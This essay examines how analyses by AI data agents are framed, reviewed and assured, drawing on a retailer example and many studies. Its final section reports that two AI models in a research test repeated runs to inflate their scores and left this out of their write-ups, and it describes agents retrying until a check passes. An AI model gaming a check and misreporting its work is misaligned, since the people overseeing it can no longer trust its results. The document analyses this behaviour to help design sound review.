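The theorem shows that, for almost every system of causes, knowing all the answers of one kind doesn't determine the answers of the next kind. The exceptions require such exact coincidences that a system chosen at random has zero probability of being one.

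In the discount example, the two stories produce the same records, but the code lowers spending by €7.50 in one and raises it by €36 in the other. Data from a million more customers wouldn't help tell them apart if the averages and proportions stayed the same. A more capable agent couldn't tell them apart either if it had only the table.

The theorem allows causal conclusions from ordinary records, but only with information from elsewhere. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal conclusions require assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations. For the retailer, the missing fact could be in an email explaining how the marketing team chose the recipients. An analyst who partly knows how the causes connect can sometimes calculate the effect from the records, though Bareinboim and colleagues show that this isn't always possible.

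The retailer could also run an experiment to answer the "doing" question directly for the customers and period it covers. The experiment generally wouldn't show which individual customers bought something because of the code.

### From an effect to a decision

Suppose an experiment confirms that the code raises average revenue per customer from €80 to €116. The manager still doesn't know whether to extend it. If the code takes 20% off every order and the goods cost the retailer 60% of their full price, the extra sales don't make up for the discount:

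| | Value at full price | Revenue | Cost of goods | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | €80 | €80 | €48 | €32 |
| 20% code | €145 | €116 | €87 | €29 |
| 10% code | €120 | €108 | €72 | €36 |

The 20% code raises revenue by 45% and lowers profit by €3 per customer. The retailer would need revenue of €128 to break even on it. The 10% code in this example brings in less revenue but more profit, and an analysis that compared only the 20% code with no code would not have included it.

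A manager whose bonus depends on revenue would gain from extending the larger discount, at the owners' expense. An agent can calculate the manager's gain and the owners' loss if someone thinks to ask, but that doesn't settle whose interests should count for more. How easily the retailer could undo a mistake also matters. A discount is easy to reverse after a month, unless customers have learned to wait for the next one.

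The future may also differ from the experiment. Deming (1975), in *Probability as a Basis for Action*, separates studies of existing things, such as a company's current stock, from studies meant to guide action on future products or patients. Analysts can make the sampling error in the first kind as small as they like, but according to Deming, nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in the second. A margin of error from last spring's experiment doesn't include the chance that a competitor will offer a bigger discount next year.

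### Health costs in place of health needs

A poor proxy can do serious harm even when an analysis predicts it accurately. Many US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programs that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Its risk score was supposed to reflect each patient's future health needs but actually predicted their future medical costs.

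They had records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, including the algorithm's inputs and scores. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the program automatically, and those above the 55th percentile went to their doctors for consideration. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had similar scores:

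| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the cutoff for automatic entry | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm treated the two groups almost equally when judged by costs, but Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score, and also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia. The algorithm underestimated their needs because the health system spent less on them. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Likely reasons include trouble getting to appointments, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors.

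The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the percentage of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This algorithm would probably have passed the checks a reviewer can apply to a pipeline. Total medical spending is clearly defined and can be traced to insurance claims, and complete, up-to-date claims would pass ordinary data tests. The hospital could also compare predicted costs with patients' actual costs the following year, and the two matched for both groups. A second algorithm from another company might well have agreed with it. A Society of Actuaries review of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, measured accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

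The comparison that exposed the problem used a separate measure of illness. Software could easily have made that comparison, but only after someone had decided that the program should select patients by illness. Cost had some justification as a target, since the programs partly aim to save money. The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions.

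Human review of individual cases did little to correct the fault. Doctors could see patients' records as well as their scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%.

Changing the target worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has reviewers check whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

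Illness is still a proxy for benefit, though. A health system wants to enroll the patients who would benefit most, and identifying them requires estimating the program's effect on each person. Choosing the sickest patients assumes that the program helps them most.

### How agents can help with framing

Agents have some advantages over Kimball's busy statistician. They can easily ask a dozen follow-up questions, and a manager may be less worried about wasting an agent's time than an expert's. Once someone explains how the retailer chose who got the code, software can also apply Pearl's rules for deciding what to adjust for.

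Anthropic gives its analytics agent an index of company documents, including roadmaps, records of decisions and the organizational structure. It says that an agent without this background will answer the literal question instead of the one people meant to ask. The background helps the agent work out which product someone means by "the Q2 launch", notice when two teams define a term differently, and ask better clarifying questions. If the retailer's planning documents explained that the discount was meant to clear old stock, an agent could point out that revenue per customer is the wrong measure of success.

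Snowflake's *The Agent Context Layer for Trustworthy Data Agents* (2026) makes a similar case, though the company sells software for this purpose. It argues that a data warehouse records the current state of things but not the decisions and debates that led there. It recommends written playbooks that tell an agent what to confirm before answering. For a question about a product's price, for example, the agent would first establish the customer segment, contract type and date. In an internal experiment on questions that spanned several areas of the business, giving the agent a plain-text description of how tables relate raised accuracy by 20%. This suggests that background helps an agent find and combine the right data, but the experiment didn't test whether the agent could recognize a badly framed question.

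The courier-bonus tasks in Argo-Bench come closer, since the models had to work out what the bonuses were for. Most models apparently failed, but Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded, so agents can catch at least some framing faults. But the tasks don't measure how often an agent would challenge a manager's premise.

Many benchmarks, including *CausalVerify*, supply the question, so they don't test whether it was the right one to ask. Real research is also hard to turn into an answer key. For *CausalVerify*, Zhang and colleagues had four language models vote on the method and direction of effect in 259 economics papers, then audited 30 of the papers without showing the auditor the models' labels. The auditor and the models agreed only weakly on direction, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample deliberately included many papers on which the models had disagreed,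 so agreement would probably be higher across the full set.

An agent that asks a good clarifying question also needs someone who can answer it. The manager may not know how a colleague selected the customers, or may be passing on a question from a director who wants something slightly different. The agent can search for these details in documents, but companies often don't write them down.

### Writing the question down

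A short written statement can catch many of these faults, and it is cheapest to write before the analysis starts. An agent can draft it from the request and the company's documents. For the retailer, it could look like this:

1. **Decision:** whether to send discount codes to all registered customers next quarter.
2. **Options:** no code, a 10% code or a 20% code.
3. **Result that would change the choice:** send the code that adds the most profit per customer, or none if neither adds at least €1.
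4. **Estimand:** the difference in average profit per registered customer over three months between sending each code and sending none. Everyone counts in the group the retailer assigned them to, whether or not they used the code.
5. **Assumptions:** the retailer assigns the codes at random, few customers pass them on, and next quarter will resemble the test period.

If the retailer had only past records, an analyst would have to make assumptions about how the retailer chose the recipients and why nothing else made them spend differently. Those are the claims to check first, because the conclusion about whether the discount in the earlier table raised or lowered spending depends on them.

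The third item also affects how much evidence the retailer needs. Hand notes that when the aim is just to pick the better of two treatments, choosing one that only appears better does no harm if the two are equally good. If two code designs cost the same and have no other drawbacks, the retailer can choose the one that did better in the test even if the difference isn't statistically significant. A permanent change to its prices would need stronger evidence.

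The person who owns the decision should then confirm the statement. One way to test it is to describe a few possible results, such as profit rising by €4, staying level or falling by €3, and ask that person what they would do in each case. If they would extend the discount regardless, the analysis can't inform the decision. If they say they mainly want to win back customers who have stopped ordering, the agent should change the estimand's population and endpoint before it writes a query.

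A reviewer who receives a finished analysis without such a statement can try to write one from the agent's reply and queries, and then ask the decision's owner about any item they can't fill in.

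## Deciding what people review

It takes time to read an agent's queries and ask a decision's owner what they meant. A company whose agent answers 1,000 questions a week has time to do this for only some of them. Reviewers also miss errors, so the company needs a rough idea of how many they miss before it decides what they should review.

### How analysts examine an AI's work

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals at a large software company review analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early tool that wrote and ran code on an uploaded file. The participants could see the AI's explanation, its code and the data at each step. In 41 of 52 reviews, they began by asking what steps the AI had taken. When they noticed a possible problem, they turned to the data a little over half the time to see whether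 it made sense.

General knowledge helped participants notice possible problems. One grew suspicious because *Jurassic World* isn't a Bollywood film, and another because 2,800 flights seemed like a lot for one day.

The AI's explanation sometimes misled participants. One question asked how many items bought in November had been returned, meaning distinct products, but the AI counted units. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what result to expect, then accepted the answer because it matched. Participants noticed no possible problem in 18 of the 52 reviews, but only 13 reviews involved a correct analysis, so in at least five reviews they noticed nothing wrong with a faulty one. They knew they were looking for errors, and their tutorial had included one to make them more alert.

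Newer agents do longer tasks, and how that work is shown to a reviewer makes a large difference. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people two tasks each, such as predicting which telecom customers would cancel. Participants had 30 minutes per task to get a sound analysis from an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6.

| What participants saw | Successful tasks | Successful tasks among people without expertise in agents |
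|---|---|---|
| The agent's raw log | 5 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| Summaries in three layers, with warnings | 9 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| MUSE: summaries in five levels, with warnings and tools for acting on them | 9 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

MUSE users fixed an average of 2.8 warnings each, compared with 0.8 for people who had the three-layer summaries. They mostly acted on warnings with an obvious fix. Warnings about method, such as testing a model on only one split of the data, led to seven requests for revision, but warnings about what the data meant led to only two, even though unverified assumptions about the tables were the most common fault. The groups were small, but the pattern is worrying because software can't easily determine what a column means, while a person who knows the business often can.

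### Finding errors in published research

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on harder material. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some were AI-led, meaning that people passed everything through ChatGPT and weren't supposed to read the article, code or data themselves.

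| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

An error counted as major if it could affect the study's claims. Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, but the differences in how many minor errors they found could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people who had ChatGPT may have shifted some of the responsibility to it.

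Even the human-only teams missed most of the errors the organizers already knew about. The study's estimates imply that they missed about 78%, compared with 85% for the average team. The participants were researchers who had most of a day to spend on one study, but no financial incentive to do well.

The experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the results for AI are out of date. A newer study is titled *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). AI systems have also become useful for finding errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several systems on 100 errors planted in papers, and only seven were missed by every system. It also cites a University of Chicago group whose best configuration found 71.6% of planted errors. These figures can't be compared directly with the human teams' figures, because planted errors may be easier to find than natural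 ones, and the 100-error test didn't measure false alarms.

All the systems in that test struggled with omissions. A person who reviews an analysis after an AI has reviewed it should therefore spend some time looking for what is missing, such as a group of customers or a cost that nobody subtracted.

### Why readers accept wrong answers

Most answers from a company's agent never reach a reviewer. Only the person who asked sees them, often in a chat. Peng and Zhao point out that this person has little to judge the answer by. A dashboard would show earlier months and related metrics, so if revenue per customer had been around €40 all year, a figure of €48 would stand out. In a chat, the figure appears without that context, and someone who doesn't follow the metric regularly has no reason to doubt it.

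An error in the analysis may also be impossible to see in the sentence that reports the result. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) used the claim that email brings in roughly 45% of website traffic from people aged 45 to 70. The researchers had removed the step that selected this age group, so the figure covered all ages. A reader could find this error only by reading the code.

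People also tend to defer to an AI when they would otherwise admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used questions that the model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. Access to its advice made people less willing to say they didn't know, even though the experiment rewarded accuracy.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Those who saw more errors used it less. Silent errors don't provide this feedback, so a manager may trust an agent more each week because nobody has noticed its mistakes.

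Prompts that make people stop and think may not help them catch an AI's errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such prompts in a writing task with AI. People missed the fewest errors with prompts about the assumptions in the AI's plan, and the most with what-if questions. The difference between these two types was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from having no prompt.

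### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

A well-known case from economics shows how much a reviewer can learn from the working file. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians cited their work when arguing for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, couldn't reproduce the figure from public data, so he asked the economists for their spreadsheet, and they sent it. In 2013, he and his colleagues Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a corrected average of 2.2% growth. They had found three main problems:

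| Problem | Type |
|---|---|
| A formula stopped five rows early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark | Spreadsheet slip |
| The calculation omitted some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand | Choice of data |
| Every country counted equally, however many years of high debt it had | Choice of weighting |

The slip is the most famous of the three, but by itself it lowered the average by only about 0.3 percentage points. The choices mattered more, especially in combination. Because of the missing years, the data included only one year of high debt for New Zealand, in which its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19 years, which averaged growth of 2.4%. With the missing years included, New Zealand's average growth was 2.6%.

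Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but defended their other decisions. They said the missing data hadn't been ready when they did the work. Equal weighting also has a rationale, because 19 consecutive years in one country aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence.

A simple automated test could have counted the countries in the average and found 15 instead of 20. Another could have listed the missing years. Choosing the weights took judgment, and software could have helped most by showing the result under both methods. None of these problems was visible in the published average. For an AI-made analysis, the agent's log of queries and results serves the same purpose as the spreadsheet. A reviewer who has only the agent's reply is in the same position as Herndon before he received the spreadsheet.

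### Which answers to review first

Agents can easily produce more than people can check. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), teams writing papers with several AI tools generated material faster than they could evaluate it together. A company in this position can rank answers by how much loss a review would be expected to prevent:

chance the answer is wrong × chance the reviewer notices × loss if people act on it

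Three signs suggest that an answer is more likely to be wrong: it came from a raw table, the question is new, or repeated runs disagreed. The provenance footer would show whether the answer came from a raw table. The agent's score on its golden set provides little evidence about new questions. Agreement between runs does not guarantee that an answer is right.

The loss depends on the stakes and on how easily the company can reverse the decision. Here are three answers for the retailer, with assumed numbers and a reviewer who notices 60% of errors:

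| Use of the answer | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss a review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan next week's packing shifts, using a raw table | 15% | €100 | €9 |
| Commit to the discount for a year, using an official metric | 2.5% | €20,000 | €300 |
| Extend the discount with the option to stop after a month, using an official metric | 2.5% | €2,000 | €30 |

The raw-table answer is six times as likely to be wrong, but reviewing it is worth the least, so a company that ranked answers only by their source would review them in the wrong order.

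When errors would be about equally serious, reviewing the items most likely to be wrong can save a lot of work. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested this on an artificial database in which 15% of the records were wrong. Reviewing the 10% of records that automated checks ranked as most suspicious found 64% of the errors, while reviewing a random 10% would have found 10%. The most that any ranking could have found was two-thirds, because there were more wrong records than reviewed ones. The errors that the checks missed were mostly plausible values. Real data would probably be harder to rank.

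The agent can help decide what people review. Peng and Zhao describe a process at Anthropic in which an agent reads each new question in the data team's channel and decides whether to answer it, investigate further or bring in a person.

### What 200 reviews catch

Suppose the retailer's agent gives 1,000 answers a week and 50 are wrong. Of the 200 answers it draws from raw tables, 30 are wrong. The data team has time to review 200 answers and notices 60% of the errors in them. That rate is optimistic compared with Brodeur and colleagues' results, though a single query is much easier to check than a published study.

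| Answers reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors left in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 200 at random | 10 | 6 | 44 |
| The 200 from raw tables | 30 | 18 | 32 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Reviewing the raw-table answers catches three times as many errors for the same amount of work. But 32 wrong answers are still in use. Reviewers missed the errors in 12 of them and never saw the other 20.

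Targeting also makes reviewers' objections more reliable. If they wrongly object to 5% of correct answers, reviewing 200 random answers would produce about ten wrong objections and six correct ones, while reviewing the raw-table answers would produce about nine wrong objections and 18 correct ones.

If the company had time for another 200 reviews, it might do best to have a second person check the same raw-table answers. That person would catch about seven of the 12 missed errors, while 200 reviews of the other answers would catch three. This assumes the second reviewer is as likely to notice an error the first one missed as any other error. Some errors are hard for everyone to notice, so the real advantage would be smaller.

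### Why some review should be random

If the team reviewed only raw-table answers, it would learn nothing about the other 800. It would catch 18 errors a week whether those 800 contained 20 errors or 100.

It could instead review 160 raw-table answers and 40 chosen at random from the rest. It would then catch about 15 errors a week instead of 18. After ten weeks, it would have reviewed 400 random answers and found about six errors. Because it notices only 60% of errors, it would estimate that those 400 answers contained 6 / 0.6 = 10 errors. That is a rate of 2.5%, or 20 errors among the 800 answers each week.

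This estimate is rough, since six errors are consistent with anything from about seven to 43 wrong answers a week. But if a new fault raised the number to 100, the team would expect to find about 30 errors in ten weeks of random reviews instead of six, and would have good reason to investigate well before the ten weeks were up.

The calculation also requires the 60% figure, which the team can estimate by adding answers with known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. As with AI reviewers, the estimate may be too high if the planted errors are easy to notice.

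Error rates can change quickly. The accuracy of Anthropic's agent on test questions fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month because the instructions it relied on had gone out of date. A retailer that measured its error rate only at launch would miss a change like this.

### Anthropic's safeguards against silent errors

Anthropic says its agent handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries, with about 95% accuracy overall. At that accuracy, about one answer in 20 is wrong, the same as in the retailer's example.

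Human sign-off on anything going to leadership and the daily comparison with approved dashboards protect the numbers most likely to affect large decisions, but other answers have less protection. Anthropic tracks how often people correct the agent, but this counts only errors that someone noticed, so it can't replace random review. The company admits it still has no robust solution to silent errors.

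Peng and Zhao recommend keeping the agent in shared channels rather than private messages. Anyone who reads the conversation can then add what they know, and the thread remains as a record. A shared channel makes it more likely that someone will notice an unusual number, though nobody in particular is responsible for checking it.

### Who is responsible

Official guidance deals with that problem by giving each task an owner. Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK government's guidance on the quality of analysis, defines four roles:

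- **The commissioner** asks for the analysis, explains what it is for and accepts the result as fit for purpose.
- **The analyst** designs the work, carries it out and tests it.
- **The assurer** reviews the analyst's tests, adds more where necessary and reports errors.
- **The approver** scrutinizes the work of the analyst and the assurer, and confirms that the checking was adequate.

One person can hold several roles for quick or simple work, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The book also requires one individual to be accountable for each role, even if a team does the work. When the retailer's manager asks an agent a question in a chat, the manager is the commissioner and the agent does the analyst's work. Nobody is the assurer unless the company appoints someone, and a named employee must still be accountable for the agent's work.

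The amount of checking should depend on the risk. The factors listed in the book include the effect on the organization and the public, how heavily the decision depends on the analysis, and how complex and new the method is. If there isn't time for enough checking, the analysis should come with a statement of its known limitations. The UK tax authority, HMRC, has a small team that independently reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its most critical models.

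Similarly, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to remain objective and enough standing in the organization to get changes made. Without that standing, a junior analyst at the retailer might spot that the discount loses money but be unable to stop the manager from extending it.

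The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, such as the average in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for such tools. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask for public input on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

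### A one-page review record

For an important decision, the retailer can write down what software checked, what a person judged and who accepts the remaining risk. Suppose it has tested a 10% discount code in an experiment, starting from a written statement of the decision and the estimand. The record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Send the 10% code to all registered customers next quarter |
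| **Answer under review** | The code raised profit by €4 per registered customer over three months |
| **Checked by machine** | Profit follows the official definition. All data tests passed. Refunds match the payment provider's statement to within €50. The groups' sizes are consistent with random assignment. A second model got the same result from its own query. |
| **Judged by a person** | The comparison fits the decision. The cost of goods includes everything that changes with sales. Next quarter should resemble the test period, apart from a holiday in its last week. |
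| **Not checked** | Whether customers will delay purchases to wait for the next code. Whether the website records every gift card order. |
| **Accountable for the analysis** | The data analyst who ran the agent |
| **Reviewed by** | A finance analyst who had no part in the work and can stop the launch |
| **Remaining risk accepted by** | The marketing manager, who has read the "Not checked" entry |
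| **Review again** | After one month, or sooner if profit per customer falls below €32, its level without a code |

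## How the line between automated and human checking moves

The retailer's one-page record lists some items under "Checked by machine" and others under "Judged by a person". Items can move between the two over time. How an item moves depends on whether it needed a person because the agent lacked information, ability or the authority to choose.

| What the agent lacks | Example | What changes it |
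|---|---|---|
| Information | Nobody has told the agent that next quarter ends with a holiday | Someone writes it down where the agent will read it |
| Ability | The agent has all the campaign records but chooses the wrong comparison | A better model |
| Authority | A larger discount would win new customers but lower this year's profit, and someone has to choose | Someone entitled to make that choice delegates it |

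A wrong answer doesn't show which of these was missing. One way to find out is to rerun the agent with the fact it seemed to lack. The courier-bonus tasks showed that missing information can account for much of an apparent weakness, though a strong model can sometimes infer what nobody wrote down.

The difference affects what a company should spend money on. Anthropic says companies often build a lot of infrastructure to work around weaknesses that disappear when models improve, and that waiting is much less work for a company that can tolerate the errors in the meantime. But waiting helps only when the problem is the model's ability. The next model can't account for the retailer's holiday either unless it can find a record of it. And someone must still authorize a model to trade profit for new customers, even if it predicts profit better than the marketing manager does.

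### Turning a correction into a check

Suppose the retailer's employees can shop at cost price, and the agent includes their orders in revenue per customer. A finance analyst replies "leave out staff orders", and has to say it again a week later. The company can turn this correction into checks that run without the analyst:

1. An agent that searches conversations for corrections finds the reply. At Anthropic, this agent also drafts a one-line fix to the documentation and sends it to the person who owns that area of the business.
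2. The owner decides whether the rule is right.
3. The data team adds the condition `is_staff = false` to the metric's definition, so every query for that metric applies it.
4. The team adds a data test that `is_staff` is never empty, because the new condition would drop orders with an empty value.
5. The team adds a golden question about revenue per customer, using data that contains at least one staff order. Without such an order, an agent that ignored the rule would still pass.

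The owner's approval matters because a correction can be wrong, or right for only one team. The warehouse manager, for example, needs to count staff orders because someone has to pack them. If an agent turned every correction into a rule, the definition of revenue would depend on the most recent correction.

The analyst no longer has to repeat the correction, but someone still has to be responsible for the rule. If the retailer starts selling through franchise shops, that person will have to decide whether the franchisees' employees count as staff.

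### When written rules go out of date

Accuracy at Anthropic fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month because the instructions were out of date. They described tables that changed every day, and the company hadn't yet set up a way to keep the instructions consistent with the tables.

Anthropic now stores the instructions alongside the code that builds the tables, so a programmer can update both in one change. If someone edits a reporting table but not the instructions, an automated check flags the edit. Other checks flag changes that would break a dashboard or make a documented metric wrong. About 90% of changes to the data models now include a change to the instructions.

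If the retailer worked this way, a programmer who replaced `is_staff` with a column called `customer_type` would have to update the metric definition, the data test and the golden question at the same time. But this only covers changes in the company's own code, so it wouldn't have caught the payment provider's switch from "done" to "completed".

Every week, Anthropic also reviews the share of queries that go through the semantic layer and the share of answers that someone corrects. It regularly deletes instructions that newer models no longer need. So automating a correction saves the analyst from repeating it, but people then have to maintain the automation.

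### What better models can and can't do

Models' abilities are changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 58% for analytical tasks, and adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A company that decided in spring which tasks needed a person should probably have reconsidered by autumn.

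The best evidence on harder kinds of judgment comes from AI research, where agents now attempt whole projects. The results seem to conflict, partly because the studies gave agents different parts of the work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems, each with a score to improve. The models chose experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing time needed to reach a comparable score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

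The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

People had also chosen the problems and how to score them. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without the scoring method. It is still the study's most relevant result for framing an analysis, because a manager who asks whether a discount "worked" hasn't supplied a scoring method either.

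The research group Epoch AI gave agents the harder task of inventing a new way to train a model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human method it had never seen, and that Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had probably seen it during training.

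This was a single task and people had set its goal, so it is weak evidence of whether an agent can choose a good question. It is more relevant to the conclusions agents write. Both models described their methods in detail even though the methods had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the existing work they had used. The retailer's manager would see only a write-up like this.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closest to studying framing in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The agent had to decide what evidence would answer each question. It debugged its own computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both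 clear rejections.

The agent's first ideas resembled the human researchers' own, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. For one paper, it had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. For the other, it tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed. The retailer's agent would make the same mistake if it tested a discount on 30 customers, found no clear effect and reported that discounts don't work.

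Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one project, but neither model is among the strongest of late 2026.

In all three studies, people supplied the question. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) instead chose its own questions and wrote five papers about them. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty and generality low, though nobody compared those ratings with human judgments. A person still influenced the questions, because the kind of research the agent did changed with the one or two sentences that person wrote to set its research area.

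### Letting a proof assistant check the reasoning

People may be able to review less of an analysis while still deciding how it is framed. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check an entire argument, accepting it only if every step follows from the stated assumptions or earlier steps. Data analysis rarely has such a strict check. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), agents that turn data into written reports mostly grade their own work.

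In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) propose using Lean in other sciences. An agent builds a model of the problem, lists its assumptions and derives an answer that Lean can check. A person reads only the assumptions and the conclusion, and can send either back.

This approach was tested on four small problems, such as when a cup of coffee will cool to 60 °C and how many fish live in a lake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all four. People had to read 292 of the 2,277 lines in the eight proofs, or about 13%.

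For the retailer's discount, the assumptions might be:

- The retailer assigned the codes at random, to groups large enough to ignore chance differences.
- Average profit was €36 per customer with the code and €32 without it.
- Next quarter will resemble the test period.

From these, Lean could certify that sending everyone the code will raise average profit by €4 per customer. But suppose the marketing team had sent the codes to heavy buyers, who would have brought in €37 each without a code. The code would then have lowered profit by €1 on each of them. The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that the conclusion is true if the assumptions are.

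An analysis that rests on several assumptions can be fragile. If it has five, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%. Assumptions that contradict each other are worse, because any conclusion can be proved from them, and Lean would accept the proof.

Medvedev and colleagues agree that a person has to confirm the assumptions, and they expect researchers to learn Lean or a similar language to read them. A marketing manager probably won't learn one, so someone would have to translate the assumptions into ordinary language, and the translation could be wrong.

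### Why verification remains a bottleneck

When machines speed up one part of an analysis, people can end up with more to check. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) explain in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that a full simulation of one particle collision takes 1 to 10 seconds, and an analysis may need a billion such simulations. At one second each, they would take a single processor about 32 years. A generative model that is 1,000 times faster could produce them in about 12 days, but physicists would then have to verify that the fast simulations preserve the right relationships between measurements.

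To test a method, physicists need something to compare its results with. They can use detailed simulations, where they know the truth, but these may not resemble real data. They can also use real data, but they have to assume it contains nothing new. They can't test a method on a phenomenon that nobody has observed yet. Grosso and colleagues therefore expect physicists to spend less time carrying out analyses and more time choosing questions and deciding when to trust automated results.

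The same could happen with Lean. If people read 13% of each proof but agents produce ten times as many proofs, people will read 1.3 times as many lines as before. Those lines would also require the most knowledge of the business. The proposal would still be worthwhile because each analysis would take less time to review, but a company that also runs many more analyses might not need fewer reviewers.

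### When a check becomes a target

A check can become less reliable once an agent's success depends on passing it, because passing the check may be easier than getting the right answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to make real progress, so they repeated almost identical training runs. Random variation then made a useless method look better. The models' transcripts show they recognized this would inflate their scores, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all.

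Even a fairly strict check can pass a bad method if the method is tried enough times. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing each time, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Similarly, if the retailer told its agent to keep working until its revenue figure matched the accounts to within 1%, the agent could try different date ranges until one happened to match.

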